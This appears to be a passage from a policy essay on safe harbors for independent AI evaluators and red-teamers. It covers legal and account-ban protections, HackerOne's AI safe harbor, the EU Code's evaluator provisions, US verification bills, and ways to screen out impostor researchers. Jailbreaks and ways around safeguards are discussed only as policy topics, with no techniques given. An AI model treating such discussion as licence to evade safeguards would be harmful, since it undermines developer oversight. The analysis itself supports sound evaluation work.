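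The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize good-faith researchers, hear appeals openly and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. In return, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that researchers stay within the agreed scope, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for a set time, usually 90 days.

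The earlier example of the researcher without a lawyer shows how much the account promise matters. With a 1% chance of a lawsuit and a 40% chance of a ban, his expected cost was 20.8 and his benefit was 20. A legal promise alone would lower the cost to 20, which only equals the benefit, so he would still have no reason to run the test. An account promise alone would remove the risk of a ban and lower the cost to 8.8, and he would run the test.

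In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other organizations, launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. According to HackerOne (2026), organizations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not take legal action against it. They also grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and support researchers if third parties bring claims. The protection covers unintended outputs and ways around a model's safeguards, which most developers' safe harbors did not cover in 2024. The announcement does not mention account bans.

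HackerOne tells its customers that they should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith and cannot withdraw protection retroactively. If the customer and researcher disagree, HackerOne says they should look to common research practice, but it does not provide for an outside judge. The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the customer owns or controls. Adopting it does not change which products a program covers, so a customer could display the badge and still leave its main chatbot out of scope.

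HackerOne does not appear to publish a list of customers that have adopted its AI safe harbor. It names Anthropic as a customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted it. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, while customers have to choose the AI version. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of an automated security testing tool, found the older one in 171 of 590 programs. It also found that 131 programs banned automated testing, which would rule out most large audits, and only two expressly allowed it. The counts for automated testing are rough because they come from a keyword search.

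Anthropic's disclosure policy has a different limitation. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that researchers may take only the actions "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. This limit suits security flaws, which one demonstration can prove, but a safe harbor for AI evaluation has to allow repeated testing. The McGill team could not have compared success rates between models if it had stopped at the first success.

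### Why the promise does not bind everyone

A developer can waive only its own rights. It cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, although its permission would make a hacking charge hard to prove. It also cannot authorize anyone to keep child sexual abuse material, so its permission makes no difference under possession laws.

Other companies and people may also have claims against the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator tests a shopping assistant that a retailer built on Claude and runs on Amazon's servers. A promise from Anthropic not to sue would not bind the retailer or Amazon. If the assistant revealed a customer's address, the customer might also have a claim. HackerOne's adopters promise to support the researcher in such cases, but the announcement does not include a promise to pay her legal fees.

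GitHub, which hosts software code, partly solves this problem through its bug bounty program. Before it passes details of a report to an affected third party, it gets the third party to commit not to take legal action against the researcher. It shares the researcher's name only if the researcher gives written permission.

### Reporting one flaw to many developers

AI evaluators often need protection from several companies at once, because a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes three proposals from the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*: a standard form for reporting flaws, legal and technical safe harbors, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would share reports across the industry and track how developers respond.

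*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields, only three let people report anonymously, and only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material. Many of the researchers consulted for the paper did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

Their alternative, also called FLARE-AI, has six required fields and produces one report for many recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more. An early question in FLARE-AI checks for child sexual abuse material, which it does not accept, and the form directs people to the authorities instead. At its launch in July 2026, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations.

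FLARE-AI mostly reduces the work of reporting, but it could increase the evaluator's legal risk. An evaluator who sends a report to ten developers may be telling all of them that she broke their terms, when only some have promised not to punish her. She can report anonymously, but a developer might still match her prompts to an account. A coordination center could follow GitHub's example and get each developer's promise not to punish her before sending it the report.

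### What the EU Code asks developers to promise

Many company lawyers are reluctant to offer a safe harbor that no law requires. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that several companies said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it that year, and Meta declined. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

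The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in English from the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to each model once it is on the market. This access must cover the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning, if available. A developer is exempt if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment.

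Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. "Technical" retaliation presumably includes closing an account, so the Code combines both halves of the 2024 proposal. The promise holds as long as evaluators:

- do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission
- do not deliberately misuse confidential user data, and delete any they come across
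- do not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the company's published disclosure procedure

Under that procedure, the company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. This limit is about six weeks, roughly half the usual 90 days.

The main weakness is that the promise seems to cover only evaluators the company selected for access. The company writes the selection criteria but must publish them. A team like McGill's, working from ordinary accounts, would probably have no protection unless the company accepted its application. The chapter also concerns "systemic" risks, so it might not cover a test of whether a chatbot gives some patients worse medical advice.

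The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the final Code also requires developers of these models to seek external evaluation in most cases. This requirement creates more work for outside evaluators but does not protect those who test models without an invitation.

### American laws and licensed evaluators

American lawmakers have focused on who may check a developer's work. Several of their measures involve independent verification organizations, which are licensed outside bodies that assess whether an AI system meets set criteria. The table lists the main measures described in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

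| Measure | Status in October 2026 | What it does for outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May | Starts a pilot with up to five approved organizations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July | Requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September | Lets the state designate verification organizations, but does not require developers to use them |
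| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Would license evaluators and protect them from lawsuits, except over willful misconduct |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July | Would have licensed evaluators assess the largest developers every six months |

Of these, only the Great American AI Act would give evaluators immunity from lawsuits, and only if they had a license. That immunity may be too broad, since it could protect a licensed evaluator who carelessly leaked a developer's secrets. Brundage and colleagues prefer safe harbors that protect auditors only if they follow established good practice.

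Two other measures deal with reporting. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. The House also passed a defense bill that would set up an AI incident and vulnerability reporting program at the Pentagon, with whistleblower protections. As described, none of these measures would stop a developer from banning a researcher who uses her own account to test a chatbot.

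### People who falsely claim to be researchers

The main objection to safe harbors is that people who want to misuse a chatbot will say they are testing it. A criminal caught asking for malware could claim to be a researcher and demand his account back.

A safe harbor leaves a chatbot's safeguards in place, so it gives criminals no new abilities. It also protects only people who meet its conditions, so it would not cover someone who uses or sells malware. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* therefore argues that judging people's conduct afterward would still deter misuse. Klyman and colleagues make the stronger claim that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway.

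That goes too far, because a published jailbreak can reach people who would never have found it themselves, and a ban can stop someone before a second attempt. The objection is therefore stronger against the promise to keep accounts open than against the promise not to sue.

Registering tests in advance would help companies tell the two groups apart. A researcher would file her plan and account details with a university or nonprofit before sending the first prompt. The company would see the plan only if it banned her, so it could not treat her account differently during the test.

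Suppose, with invented numbers, that 250 banned users claim to be researchers and 50 of them are telling the truth, so only 20% of the claims are true. If 40 of the real researchers and four of the 200 impostors had registered a plan, 40 of the 44 registered claims, or 91%, would be genuine. But the ten real researchers who had not registered would lose out. Impostors would also learn to file plans, and if 40 of them did, only half of the registered claims would be genuine.

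Someone would therefore have to compare each plan with what the user did. An independent panel would be better placed to do this than the company, which might not want to reinstate a critic. Anthropic alone receives far too many appeals for a small panel to read, but the panel would need to read only those with a registered plan.

The 2024 proposal also suggested letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give them access through the institutions' API keys. The institution would be responsible for any misuse. This would screen out more impostors but could exclude hobbyists, and a company might accept only friendly institutions as partners. The company could also recognize the keys, which would spoil any test of how it treats ordinary customers.

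Registration and review cannot undo the harm if an impostor gets instructions for a biological weapon, so evaluators must get approval before they test models on the most dangerous subjects.

### Delegating the most dangerous tests

Some tests are better left to a few authorized teams, such as government staff with security clearances or, once Britain's testing defense is in use, the organizations it covers. Delegation addresses much of the ethical concern as well as the legal one, because secure facilities reduce the chance that something dangerous will leak, but it also means that few people can check the results.

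A small group of licensed evaluators may all overlook the same risks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites a warning that evaluators and developers' staff often share social networks and ideas about risk, which could produce a "monoculture". It also describes a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The risk from a chatbot that gives bad advice to suicidal teenagers might never meet that threshold.

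Licensing more organizations would not solve this if they all had similar staff and the same mandate. A government could instead license separate groups for different subjects and let outsiders propose tests. It should also make clear that people without a license may still run ordinary tests. Otherwise, developers could cite the licensing system to argue against testing by anyone without a license.

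### Pooled payment, rotation and legal defense

Changing how evaluators are paid could make them less worried about offending developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many evaluation organizations are small, so they risk becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a pooled fund that developers would have to pay into. A separate administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take their securities to another rating agency if the first refused to give them a top rating. The fund would prevent developers from shopping around in this way. The proposal also includes a reserve to pay for repeat evaluations, which neither the developers nor the original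 evaluator could veto. But an evaluator paid by the fund would still depend on the developer for data and answers to questions.

Rotating evaluators would also reduce the pressure to protect future projects with a developer, which led the evaluator in the earlier example to leave out a minor finding. If she knew that another team would do the next evaluation, she would lose nothing by publishing it. The new team might also notice anything she had missed. But each new team would need time to learn how the company works, and there may not be enough qualified teams to take turns.

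A legal defense fund would help people who have no lawyer. Security researchers already have such a fund, the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, which Google helped start in 2023. In the original example, a fund that halved the cost of a lawsuit would have persuaded the researcher without a lawyer to run the test, but it would make almost no difference to someone mainly worried about a ban.

### Declaring what was not tested

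The cheapest remedy is a declared exclusion, a published statement of what an evaluation did not test and why. It needs no new law and usually no permission from the developer. A chatbot audit might include a statement like this:

> We did not test for child sexual abuse material because the output could be illegal to possess. We planned to test protections for teenagers by registering accounts as 14-year-olds, but stopped because the terms forbid false details. We would run this test if the developer promised not to close our accounts. We tested only in English and French because we could not afford reviewers for other languages. We are withholding one finding until March 1 so that the developer can fix the flaw. Our lack of findings on these subjects is not evidence of safety.

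The statement separates legal limits from financial ones, and the developer can see from it which promise would change the evaluators' decision. If many reports used the same list of subjects, readers could quickly see which subjects nobody had tested.

Exclusions can also discourage developers from withholding information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result. A company that refused to hand over its records would then get that result instead of a pass.

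Evaluators cannot include tests they never thought of in a list of declared exclusions, and some will give a harmless reason, such as lack of time, when they were really afraid of the developer. A very detailed list could also show attackers where nobody has looked, but it is usually enough to name the subject of a skipped test without describing the attack.

### Which gaps to open, delegate or leave

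The table sorts some of the main gaps by the remedy that suits them best.

| Gap | Best approach | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that produce self-harm advice or hate speech | Permission | Promises covering both lawsuits and accounts |
| Treatment of teenagers and other kinds of user | Permission | Consent to invented users, without having to identify the accounts in advance |
| Child sexual abuse material | Delegation | A legal defense and secure handling |
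| Detailed weapons knowledge | Delegation | Cleared or specialist teams, with a second team to check the results |
| Models used only inside a company | Delegation | Inside access and a right to publish |
| Effects of a dangerous chatbot on people in crisis | Leave untested and declare | Simulated users and records of past harm as partial substitutes |
| How many people a model could persuade to join a terrorist group | Leave untested and declare | Tests of whether the model tries |

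The right approach can depend on the country where the evaluator works. An American university cannot rely on a British legal defense against US federal charges, so for now its researchers should not run tests for child sexual abuse material, and should say in their reports that they haven't.
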